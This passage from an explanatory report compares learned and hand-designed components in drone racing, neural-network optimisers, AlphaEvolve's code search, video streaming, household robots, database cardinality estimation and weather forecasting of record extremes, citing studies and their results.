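Gate progress also differs slightly from the task. Over a completed lap, the progress terms add up to roughly the length of the course, however long the lap takes. A faster lap scores higher mainly because the training method gives less weight to later rewards. Song and colleagues list gate progress as one of three stand-ins for lap time, and its advantage is that it doesn't prescribe the route between the gates.

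### Later racing results

If a restrictive score held optimal control back, a less restrictive one should improve its performance. *MPCC++* (2024) describes an improved contouring controller that no longer has to follow a predefined optimal trajectory. It matched the lap times of the best learned policy, and its safety constraints prevented collisions with the gates. However, the new controller also corrects for aerodynamic effects missing from the simplified model, so the less restrictive score may not account for all of the improvement.

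Learning also has an advantage unrelated to the score, because it can move computation from the flight to training. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) points out that MPC needs a lot of computing power during the flight, which often forces it to look only a short way ahead. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) measured the effect of this computation in drone races. A planner that took the opponent's reactions into account beat ordinary MPC at moderate speeds but lost its advantage at higher speeds, because it took too long to decide. A learned version removed this algorithm deficit by doing the heavy computation in advance. It made decisions about 14 times faster and outperformed both planners.

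Training a component on a related task first can work better than training it only on the final task. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, trained a network to regain control of a skidding car. They first rewarded it for racing, which taught it to drift, and then for recovering quickly. Across 294 simulated skids, it recovered nearly three times as often as a standard hand-designed path tracker. It also outperformed a model predictive controller and a network trained only on recovery, which had missed the useful practice that racing provided.

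Good racing scores are also weak evidence that a controller will work in new surroundings. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), earlier learned controllers for courses with obstacles either overfitted to a single track or trained on conditions so varied that they often failed and transferred poorly to unseen real scenes.

### A learned optimiser with a computable score

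Training neural networks seems an ideal job for a learned component. An optimiser is the rule that changes a network's weights at each training step. It starts from the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the training loss, the network's error on its training examples. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser, scales each weight's step using running averages of that weight's past gradients. The final training loss is a natural score for an optimiser, and a computer can calculate it without human judgement.

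Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, used that score to train an optimiser that is itself a neural network. VeLO has two levels:

- For each block of weights in the model, a larger network reads summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed.
- The larger network then generates the weights of a tiny network with four units per layer. The tiny network reads the gradient history of each individual weight and outputs the change to make.

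To train VeLO, Metz and colleagues made small random changes to its parameters, used each variant to train a model from start to finish, and moved the parameters towards the variants that ended with a lower training loss. They repeated this on a huge range of small image, language and other tasks. This took about 4,000 months of computing time on one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

They then tested VeLO on 83 fairly small tasks that each take under an hour on one chip. They ran it for 10,000 steps and measured how many steps Adam, with a tuned step size, needed to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam.

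These tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on. Elsewhere, Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and that its performance worsened as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps. In one of two set-ups where VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the robot learned only to stand still.

### An independent test

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers, at their default settings, on four larger workloads from a public benchmark: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying photographs and predicting properties of molecules. For each workload, the benchmark records how long each optimiser takes to reach a target, measured either on the training examples (a training target) or on new ones (a validation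 target). A combined score of 1 means the optimiser was the fastest on every workload.

| Optimiser | Training, by time | Training, by steps | Validation, by time | Validation, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told to expect a run 25% shorter | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Within the time limit, Adam reached all four training targets and VeLO reached one. On the validation targets, VeLO reached three and Adam one. VeLO had been trained to reduce training loss, but it outperformed Adam only on validation, which was not part of its training objective.

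Rezk and colleagues suggest that the validation result was partly an accident. A model that fits its training examples too closely does worse on new ones, so an optimiser that reduces the training loss less effectively can produce a model that scores higher on the validation set. The photograph results fit this explanation. VeLO's model was right on 97.4% of the training images and 72.9% of the validation images, while Adam's was right on 98.6% and 69.9%.

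### Testing the explanations

Long runs may explain some of VeLO's failures to reach the training target, but they do not explain the overall pattern. The benchmark runs were all shorter than 200,000 steps. VeLO missed the target on the shortest run, of about 7,500 steps, and reached it only once, on a run of about 75,000.

The choice of target might also have been unfair to VeLO. VeLO was trained to reach a low loss at the end of a run, and it often makes much of its progress just before the end, while the benchmark scores optimizers on how early they reach a target. Configuring VeLO for a shorter run should have corrected for this, but it barely changed the training scores. When Rezk and colleagues instead compared training losses after a fixed number of steps, VeLO was best on only one of the four workloads.

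The remaining explanation, unfamiliar workloads, fits the evidence better. VeLO did well on tasks like those it had trained on and badly on much larger models and on reinforcement learning. The compute needed for scoring helps explain the gap. The score was easy to define, but every evaluation of the optimiser required a complete training run, which took too much compute on the tasks that mattered most. Metz and colleagues therefore sampled quick tasks more often than slow ones, and few of the training tasks were even 5% of the size at which VeLO began to perform poorly.

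Rezk and colleagues add that Adam's default schedule for shrinking its steps may have been better than the tuned settings Metz and colleagues compared against. Four workloads are also too few to rank optimisers in general.

### Learned and hand-designed optimisers in 2026

A learned optimiser can also generalise without more representative training tasks. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimiser in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, using only small networks that classify images of 8 by 8 pixels. The optimiser outperformed both VeLO and a tuned AdamW (a variant of Adam) on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its training tasks. In a test on photographs, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps.

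Celo2 relies more on hand design. The user chooses the step size, which VeLO had to learn, and a fixed formula rescales each update so that its size does not depend on the task. Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser. This step treats a block of weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers, and evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's directions. The network learns only what remains, and that part transfers well. Celo2 takes less computation to train, but users have to tune the step size again. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven values for each task.

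Celo2 was competitive with Muon, but hand-designed optimisers still dominate large training runs. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls AdamW the standard for language models. It also cites evidence that Muon needs about half as much computation as AdamW to pretrain models with billions of parameters, and that developers used Muon for the Kimi K2 models.

A computable score helps people who design optimisers by hand as well as programs that learn them. Muon's designers could try an idea, train a model and look at the loss. Unlike the drone engineers, they did not need a substitute score to make the mathematics manageable, so learning had no advantage in the score it could use.

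### Searching for code instead of training a network

A clear score also lets an automated search write ordinary code. In AlphaEvolve, the Google system that searched for a better packing of hexagons, a language model proposes changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores the resulting programs, and the highest-scoring ones go into the prompt for the next round. Like AutoHarness's legality checkers, the result is a learned component that an engineer can read, and nobody has to train or run a neural network for the job itself.

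Google's 2025 white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes an application to Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has idle processors cannot take more jobs, which strands the processors. Starting from the rule already in use, the search found one that gives each candidate machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

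where *c* is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processors, and *m* is the same ratio for memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when *c* = *m*, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up both resources evenly.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has *c* = *m* = 0.25 and scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.125, and scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score. Placing it on the second would leave only 2 processors to use the remaining 56 gigabytes of memory.

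The search scored candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen and installed it across all its data centres. Measurements after installation matched the simulator's result, an average recovery of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025, the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

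Google chose this code over a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. The white paper says the code performed better, without giving figures, and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The code only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste resources but cannot send a job to a machine that lacks room for it. The same safeguard would apply to a neural network used in its place.

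The practice has spread since then. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, the system found rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data) that would previously have taken people months to find.

### One rule for each workload

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, argue that people should stop writing such rules by hand because no single rule suits every workload and experts cannot write new ones fast enough. Neural networks can adapt to each workload, but they are opaque, slow to run and hard to make safe. Dwivedula and colleagues propose that engineers specify the goal, the constraints and the test, and let a search write the code.

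One experiment searched for rules that decide what a cache deletes when it is full. Each search used a recording of requests to one storage system. Over 20 rounds, a small language model wrote 500 candidate rules, and a simulator counted how often the requested item was missing from the cache under each rule. Each of the eight searches produced a rule that matched or beat 14 existing methods on that search's recording. Together, the searches cost about $7 in language-model fees.

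The results were weaker on other recordings from the same two collections. Individual searched rules beat all 14 methods on between 14% and 64% of these recordings. GDSF, a hand-designed method from 1998, had the best average performance in both collections, so the title overstates the evidence. Dwivedula and colleagues wanted rules that suit one workload, not general ones, but someone would then have to notice when the workload changes and run a new search. They also didn't compare their rules with the neural caching policies they hoped to replace.

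A second trial shows that code can pass a safety check and still perform poorly. The search generated 100 rules for controlling network traffic inside the Linux operating system, where a bug can crash the whole machine. Linux's built-in checker accepted 63 at the first attempt and 19 more after the language model revised them using the error messages. On a simulated connection, some of the accepted rules used 98% of the available capacity and others only 23%.

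Search also requires design work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that, though they put their knowledge into the score instead of the program, they spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### How much a clear score decides

A clear error criterion is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a learned component to outperform a hand-designed one. VeLO's score could be calculated exactly on every training task, yet it did worse than Adam on new tasks. Celo2 was trained on the average loss of tiny image classifiers, which has no value in itself, and then outperformed AdamW on a language model. Reinforcement learning needs some score that ranks attempts in a useful order, but a proxy that takes little compute can be enough if improvements on it carry over to the real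 task.

The conditions that Wei and Karpathy proposed therefore describe where practice is possible better than they predict which kind of component will perform better. The drone experiments suggest the narrower rule that a clear score gives learning an advantage when the hand-designed method cannot optimise that score and has to pursue a more restrictive goal. When engineers can use the same score to test their own designs, or to search for readable code, the advantage depends on other things, such as how well the training tasks represent the real ones and how much of the solution people already know.

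## Tests under realistic conditions: video streaming, household robots and databases

Simulators and benchmarks let researchers test every method under the same conditions, but those conditions may differ from those in actual use. Other researchers have compared learned and hand-designed components on the live internet, in people's homes, and on databases whose contents keep changing.

### Choosing picture quality on an uncertain connection

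A streaming service cuts each video into short chunks and stores every chunk in several versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. The viewer's device plays from a buffer of chunks that have already arrived. If the next chunk takes longer to arrive than the buffer lasts, the picture freezes. A component has to choose a version of each chunk without knowing how fast the connection will be over the next few seconds.

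Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, studied this choice on Puffer, a website they built at Stanford University. Puffer's chunks last about two seconds and come in ten versions, and the buffer holds up to 15 seconds. They scored each chunk as

*Q* − |*Q* − *Q*ₚ| − 100 × max(*T* − *B*, 0)

where *Q* is the picture quality of the chunk, *Q*ₚ is the quality of the previous chunk, *T* is the number of seconds the chunk takes to arrive, and *B* is the number of seconds of video in the buffer. Quality is in decibels of SSIM, a measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original. A freeze of a tenth of a second costs as much as 10 decibels of quality. For any version the component might choose, *T* is the only unknown in the formula.

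The trial compared five algorithms:

- BBA, a simple hand-designed rule, sets a size limit according to how full the buffer is and sends the best-looking version within that limit.
- MPC-HM uses model predictive control, like the hand-designed drone controllers, to plan several chunks ahead. It predicts the connection's speed with a fixed formula, the harmonic mean of the last five measurements.
- RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious version of MPC-HM.
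- Pensieve is a neural network that picks the version directly. It trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed recorded connection speeds.
- Fugu has the same controller and score as MPC-HM, but a neural network trained on Puffer's own traffic predicts the arrival time *T*.

### The Puffer trial

Puffer streams six television channels free to anyone in the United States who signs up. It randomly assigned each session to an algorithm, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main experiment ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, totaling 13.1 years of video.

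| Algorithm | Average visit (minutes) | Picture quality (dB) | Seconds frozen per hour of viewing | Variation in quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | 32.1 | 16.56 | 6.8 | 1.11 |
| MPC-HM | 30.8 | 16.61 | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 31.0 | 16.01 | 4.3 | 0.98 |
| Pensieve | 31.6 | 16.26 | 6.1 | 1.05 |
| Fugu | 33.6 | 16.64 | 4.7 | 0.74 |

The simple buffer rule delivered a better picture than Pensieve, and the difference in freezing between them was within the margin of error. Fugu did best on everything except freezing. RobustMPC-HM had slightly less freezing than Fugu but the worst picture of the five.

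The comparison between Fugu and MPC-HM is the most informative, because only the predictor differs. Replacing MPC-HM's hand-written formula with Fugu's trained network reduced freezing by about 40%.

These figures are less precise than the size of the trial suggests. Only 4% of streams froze, so a few bad connections can shift an algorithm's average. Even with about two and a half years of video per algorithm, the 95% confidence interval on the time streams spent frozen was between ±13% and ±21% of the average. Earlier papers had reported improvements of 3% to 25% from recorded connections or from live tests that lasted hours or days. Yan and colleagues calculate that reliably distinguishing two algorithms that differ by 15% takes about two years of video.

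The estimate of how much longer people watched with Fugu also fell as data came in, from 10–20% in a preprint based on 8.5 years of video (Yan and colleagues, 2019) to 5–9% in the final paper. The whole effect came from sessions of more than three hours, and the researchers do not know what caused it.

### The same network with different training data

Yan and colleagues also trained a version of Fugu in an emulator, where real browsers played video over an artificial connection that replayed speeds recorded by the US communications regulator. On Puffer, this version did far worse than every other algorithm. It had the same network design, controller and score as the successful version, so the training data is the likely cause.

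The hand-designed controller did not protect viewers from the bad predictor. Fugu is a hybrid, but it has no robustness guarantee like the one in the ski-rental problem, because nothing limits how much the controller relies on the predictor.

Tests in the emulator were also misleading. Pensieve had the least freezing of the five algorithms there and the buffer rule did not stand out, so there was little reason to choose the buffer rule over Pensieve based on those results.

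The researchers retrained Pensieve on connection speeds recorded on Puffer. It improved but was still significantly worse than both BBA and Fugu, so unrepresentative data does not fully explain its results. Another possible reason is that recorded speeds stay the same whatever the algorithm chooses, whereas the speed of a real connection depends partly on the size of the chunk. Fugu's network avoids this problem because it learns from real chunks and how long they took.

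Pensieve was also trained to maximise the amount of data per second instead of picture quality, and it had no information about how each version of the video would look. It came second to BBA in data per second. Yan and colleagues accept that Pensieve might do better if trained on picture quality, so the trial is not a clean test of reinforcement learning.

Training Pensieve on live viewers would have been very slow. Reinforcement learning has to detect how a small change in behaviour affects the score, and scores on Puffer are so noisy that this could take years of video. Fugu's predictor is easier to train because the server can measure how long each chunk took to send a few seconds after predicting it. Yan and colleagues limited the learned part to this prediction, which gave it a clear measure of error that the task as a whole lacked.

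Fugu's results still depended on the quality of its network's predictions. Replacing the network with a linear formula fitted to the same kind of data raised freezing to 2.5 times Fugu's level. A version that predicted a single arrival time instead of a range of probabilities froze five times as much as Fugu.

Fugu's network was retrained every day on the previous two weeks of traffic, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well. Network conditions on Puffer apparently changed slowly enough for old data to remain useful. But all this traffic came from one server at one university, and Yan and colleagues warn that Fugu might still fail for a user on an unfamiliar kind of network.

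### Finding a sofa in an unfamiliar home

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) studied a similar question with household robots in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*. They put a wheeled robot in a home it had no map of and told it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. This is harder than the PointGoal task in the earlier simulations, where the robot is given the position of its goal. A trial succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the right kind of object after at most 200 steps and at most 20 collisions.

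They compared three approaches. The classical one builds a top-down map, marks the objects it recognises, and heads for the nearest unexplored area until the target appears. The modular one is the same except that a trained network uses the map and the target to choose where to search, so it can learn, for example, which rooms usually contain a bed. The end-to-end one uses a single network to turn camera and depth images into movements. The classical robot was also a hybrid, because it recognised objects with a network trained on photographs.

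| Approach | Success in simulation | Success in six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

Each approach had 60 trials in the homes, enough to show that the end-to-end network was much worse. The evidence that the modular approach beats the classical one is weaker, because the gap is only six trials and could be due to chance.

The 77% and 23% figures also come from two different networks. Gervet and colleagues trained four end-to-end versions and tried each one ten times in one home. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten trials, so they sent another version, which had scored 48% in simulation, to the six homes. That network's score fell from 48% in simulation to 23% in the homes, a loss of about half.

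Scores in the simulator were a misleading guide to how the four versions performed in a real home. The researchers first matched the training camera to the robot's, then switched to an object recogniser trained on real photographs, and finally dropped the reinforcement learning stage, keeping only imitation of example routes. Each change lowered the score in simulation, from 77% to 71%, then 61%, then 48%. In the real home, the robot succeeded in none of ten trials with the first two versions, one with the third and three with the fourth. Ten trials are too few to measure the effect of any one change, but a designer who relied on the simulator would have chosen the first version, which failed every trial in the home.

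### Why the map worked in both places

Gervet and colleagues blame the simulated images, which are made from 3D scans of homes and do not look quite like real ones. They measured the difference with networks that outline and label the objects in a picture. A network trained on simulated images had an average precision of 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. A network trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real photographs and 0.35 on simulated images.

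The end-to-end network had to act on those images at every step, so its mistakes could accumulate. The modular robot's search network also trained in simulation, but its input was a map rather than camera images. The map had 5-centimetre cells, and a couch appeared on it as a patch of cells labelled "couch". Such a map looks much the same in a simulator and a real home. The network that recognised the couch had trained on real photographs, so each learned part received the kind of input it had trained on.

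This does not prove that dividing the job into parts was necessary. Gervet and colleagues did not test a single network that received labelled images instead of raw ones, which they acknowledge as a limitation of the study. They also list other ways to close the gap between simulation and reality, such as training on real data or randomly varying the simulated images, although they considered random variation on the scale of whole houses an open problem. The 23% is a result for one design trained on the simulated homes of 2022, and a network trained on far more varied or realistic images might do much better.

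The modular robot did better in real homes than in simulation partly because the simulator had faults. In simulation it failed 18.6% of the time, and more than half of those failures came from not recognising objects, some of which were too distorted in the scans to identify. Object recognition caused none of its six failures in the real homes. Five of those came from the depth sensor, which gave wrong readings for mirrors and television screens and sometimes made an open doorway look blocked. The simulator modelled a perfect depth sensor, so engineers who used it to decide what to fix would have worked on object recognition rather than the depth sensor.

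Gervet and colleagues call the modular approach "very reliable" because it succeeded in 90% of trials, but the trials cannot show that it is reliable as this report defines the term. A robot that fails one time in ten may be good enough to look for a couch. However, a trial could count as a success with up to 20 collisions, and the measure did not separate minor collisions, such as brushing a chair, from serious ones, such as knocking over a child.

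### Guessing how many rows a query returns

A database can usually run a query in many ways that return the same answer at very different speeds. To list recent films with high ratings, for example, it might find the recent films first and then check their ratings, or find the highly rated films first. The better choice depends on how many rows each step produces. The query optimiser, which makes the choice, must estimate those numbers before the query runs, a task called cardinality estimation. A complex query can need thousands of estimates, so each one has to be fast.

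PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, summarises each column separately and assumes that the columns are unrelated. Suppose a table lists a million cars, of which 10% are Toyotas and 2% are Corollas. For a query about Toyota Corollas, PostgreSQL would estimate that 10% × 2% = 0.2% of the rows match, or 2,000. The correct number is 20,000, because every Corolla is a Toyota. Researchers measure such mistakes by the q-error, which is the larger of the estimated and true row counts divided by the smaller, or 10 in this example.

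The task looks ideal for learning because the built-in assumption is often wrong and the database can produce training examples by counting rows. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, compared five learned estimators with nine conventional ones on four real database tables, using 10,000 queries for each. The table below gives the 99th percentile of the q-error, the level that only the worst 1% of queries exceeded.

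| Data | PostgreSQL | Best conventional method | Best learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 58 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Forest | 71 | 17 | 7.0 |
| Power | 235 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| DMV | 3,255 | 10 | 1.4 |

Wang and colleagues made the same comparison for the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum error. The best learned method had the lower error in 15 of the 16 comparisons. However, much of the improvement over PostgreSQL did not require a neural network. On DMV, the largest table, randomly sampling 1.5% of the rows reduced the error from 3,255 to 10, although it used more memory than PostgreSQL's summaries.

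The learned methods were also slower to prepare. The databases collected their statistics in seconds, while Naru, the most accurate learned estimator overall, took more than four hours to train on DMV, even with a graphics processor.

Long training times matter when data changes. Wang and colleagues added 20% more rows to each table and spread the test queries over a fixed period after the change. If an estimator needs 75 minutes of a 100-minute period to update, it answers three quarters of the queries with its old model. When changes were frequent, the learned estimators often fell behind, and some never finished updating. DeepDB, a learned estimator, updates quickly but assumes that the relationships between columns stay the same. In one test on DMV, its errors were about 100 times as large as a commercial database's. When changes were less frequent, learned estimators could do better.

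Wang and colleagues made this test harsh by sorting the values in each column of the new rows, so that the columns were as strongly related as possible. Ordinary growth in a table would probably do less harm to an old model.

### Accurate estimates that make no sense

Some learned estimators produced inconsistent estimates. When Wang and colleagues narrowed a query's range from 320–800 to 340–740, the true number of rows fell, but one estimator's estimate rose by 61%. They also ran the same query 2,000 times through Naru, which uses random sampling. Its estimates ranged from 0 to 5,992 rows, while the true number was 1,036.

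The researchers proposed five rules that any estimator ought to obey:

- A stricter condition never increases the estimate.
- If a query is split into parts, the estimates for the parts add up to the estimate for the whole.
- The same query always gets the same estimate.
- A query that covers the whole table returns every row.
- A query with an impossible condition returns none.

Naru violated three of these rules, and three other learned estimators violated four. Only DeepDB satisfied them all. It combines simple histograms by addition and multiplication, and this structure guarantees that it satisfies the rules. But satisfying them did not make it more accurate. Its worst error on DMV was 5,086, compared with 16 for Naru.

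Illogical estimates cause practical problems even if they are accurate on average. Users expect a query to run faster when they add a condition, and an engineer cannot easily investigate a complaint about a slow query if the estimate changes every time. *MonoM* (Yi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) still describes violations of logical rules, such as the rule that adding a condition should not raise the estimate, as a significant barrier to using learned estimators in production.

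Other recent papers also find that few companies use learned cardinality estimators. *ZeroCard* (2025) reports that very few learned methods have reached practical systems, mainly because they depend on access to data, past queries and retraining. *Bespoke-Card* (Wehrstein, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional estimators as still the main choice in production databases. Most database makers do not rely on learned components for cardinality estimation, even though the task has a clear error criterion and learned components have performed well on it for years.

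### Keeping up with changing data

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is an exception. *ByteCard* (2024) describes how its engineers built learned estimators into the company's data warehouse. Conditions there may suit learning better than most. *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads* (2025) reports that customer data at ByteDance typically stays the same for a week, while each database collects more than 2 million queries on average. The paper's estimator therefore retrains weekly. This fits Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's point that whether learning works depends on how fast things change relative to the supply of new data.

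Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *CardOOD* that estimators trained on past queries perform much worse when new queries differ from the old ones.

One response is to use learned models only where there is recent evidence. *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (Yi, Abu-el-Haija and colleagues, 2025) replaces one large network with many small models, each for a single query pattern. The models learn from the true row counts that the database records as queries run. For new patterns, the system uses the conventional estimator. On about 5,000 queries that followed only 40 templates, this saved 7.5 minutes of running time, more than 30%, with 37 seconds of overhead. *TiCard* (2025) also keeps the conventional estimator and trains a model to correct its estimates.

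*SWatcher+* (Liu, Capol and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of ordinary code around an existing learned estimator of row counts. For each condition in a query, the code checks whether a correct row count would have led the optimiser to a faster plan. If so, it starts keeping an exact count for that condition, which it updates whenever a matching row is inserted or deleted. It uses these counts to correct the learned estimates immediately and retrains the model only when the list of corrections gets too long.

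They tested this on simulated updates that gradually replaced all the data in the changing tables. The figures below, in seconds, are for 3,000 queries of one type.

| Strategy | Running the queries | Extra work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 1,088 | 5 | 1,093 |
| Retrain once | 1,035 | 44 | 1,079 |
| Retrain six times | 1,014 | 178 | 1,192 |
| SWatcher+ | 986 | 31 | 1,017 |

Frequent retraining made the queries faster, but it took more time than it saved. SWatcher+ did not need to retrain the model in this test. It beat regular retraining on 14 of 16 types of query, even though Liu and colleagues chose the best retraining schedule for each type after seeing the results. They did not compare it with PostgreSQL's own estimator, so the experiment shows how to maintain a learned estimator but not whether to use one.

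More accurate estimates sometimes made queries slower. When Liu and colleagues gave PostgreSQL the exact number of rows matching each monitored condition in three types of query, between 16% and 33% of the queries took at least 50 milliseconds longer. PostgreSQL combined the correct numbers with wrong assumptions about how tables join, which led to worse plans. SWatcher+ reduces this problem by also correcting the estimates for joins. On the queries in the table above, its estimates were less accurate than those of an older correction method, but the queries ran faster. The q-error is easy to compute, but a lower q-error does not guarantee the faster queries that users want.

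Another approach avoids most retraining by having AI write the estimator as code. In *Bespoke-Card*, one AI agent plans which statistics to collect for a particular database, a second writes the program, and an automatic test scores the program's estimates against true row counts. When the data changes, the database only has to collect the statistics again. On a standard set of queries, the median q-error fell from 190.5 with PostgreSQL to 11.5, and the total running time fell by a third. The agents took less than an hour and cost less than $10. Wehrstein and colleagues measured these gains on the same queries that guided the agents, so they may be smaller on unfamiliar queries.

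### Training data and the division of labour

In all three fields, the source of the training data and the job given to the learned part mattered at least as much as the choice between learning and hand design. Puffer provides the best evidence about data, because the two versions of Fugu had the same design but different training data, and they finished at opposite ends of the ranking. The results from homes and databases are harder to interpret because the methods also differed in their inputs and in how long they took to update.

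Representative data can come from simulation. The modular robot's search network learned in simulated homes and worked in real ones because its input was a map. The simulation has to match reality only in the input that the learned part receives, and designers can choose that input when they divide up the system.

Dividing the work well between learned and hand-designed parts does not guarantee a good system. Fugu's controller made poor choices when its predictor was badly trained, and PostgreSQL's optimiser sometimes chose worse query plans when it was given more accurate estimates. Engineers therefore have to test the parts together, under the conditions in which they will be used, even if each part does well in its own tests.

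The amount of testing needed depends on the harm a failure can cause. A bad row estimate can make a database query slow but cannot change its answer, because every plan the optimiser considers returns the same rows. A bad prediction on Puffer can freeze a television programme. A robot can hurt someone, and Gervet and colleagues used a laser scanner to detect collisions whichever method was steering. Even 60 trials without an injury would, by the rule of three, rule out only an injury rate above about 5% per trial.

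## Weather forecasting: how the error measure changes the winner

Weather services can check their forecasts against the real atmosphere every day, which avoids many of the problems of testing in simulators. Yet in 2026 researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether physics-based or learned models are better at forecasting record-breaking weather. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured error.

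### Two ways to make a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and water to calculate how each cell changes. Scientists know these equations well, but clouds and many other processes are smaller than a cell, so the model has to represent them with approximate formulas.

To build a learned weather model, engineers train a network on past states of the atmosphere to predict the state six or twelve hours later. The network forecasts further ahead by using its own prediction as the next input. Most of these models contain no equations of motion.

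Forecasting meets most of the checklists' criteria for learning. New observations arrive every day, and a computer can easily score a forecast temperature against the measured one. Training data is available from ERA5, a reconstruction of more than 50 years of past weather that blends observations and physics (Pinnington, 2026).

Most learned models still depend on physics-based ones for their starting point. A forecast has to start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere, including places without instruments. Weather centres produce this estimate, called an analysis, by combining the latest observations with a physics-based forecast. Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) are working on networks that forecast directly from observations instead.

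This dependence means that a change to the physics-based system can harm the learned one. ECMWF (2026) found that its learned ensemble performed worse when it started from the output of an upgraded physics-based system, an example of the distribution shift described in the theory section. Engineers fine-tuned a new version on data from the upgraded system, and the centre switched to both new versions on 12 May 2026.

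### How weather centres use both

ECMWF has run its learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, and about 1,000 times less energy use per forecast. In July, the centre added a learned ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. The ensemble takes less than a minute to run on one graphics processor, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, and it outperforms the physics-based ensemble on most measures of accuracy and reliability.

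The US weather agency NOAA deployed its own learned models in December 2025, along with a hybrid that pools the forecasts of a learned ensemble and a physics-based one. The hybrid consistently outperforms either ensemble alone, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) instead pull the large-scale patterns of a physics-based forecast towards a learned forecast and use the physics equations to compute the smaller structures.

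### Record heat, cold and wind

Average scores barely reflect how well a model forecasts extreme weather, because extremes are rare. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models on records alone in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They defined a record as a temperature or wind speed on land more extreme than any in the ERA5 data for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

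One study compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Across all weather in 2020, the learned models generally had smaller errors, except that Pangu-Weather was not better than HRES on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The gap was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

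The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to extrapolate. They argue that a learned model interpolates between past weather patterns, while the equations in a physics-based model also hold in unprecedented conditions.

### Why an average misses records

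Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, offer a different explanation. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, whereas HRES outputs one physically possible course of the weather, which can be. Comparing the two therefore confuses a difference in the type of forecast with a difference in quality.

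Suppose that the previous record temperature is 38°C and that on 80 days out of 100 the temperature is certain to reach 30°C. Of the other 20 days, 10 reach 30°C and 10 reach 40°C, and nobody can tell in advance which. A physics-based model forecasts 40°C on all 20 uncertain days. A learned model with the same information forecasts the average, 35°C, because that minimizes squared error. Both models correctly forecast 30°C on the other 80 days.

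| | Physics-based run | Learned average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all 100 days | 10 | 5 |
| Mean squared error, 10 record days | 0 | 25 |
| Records forecast correctly | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 10 | 0 |

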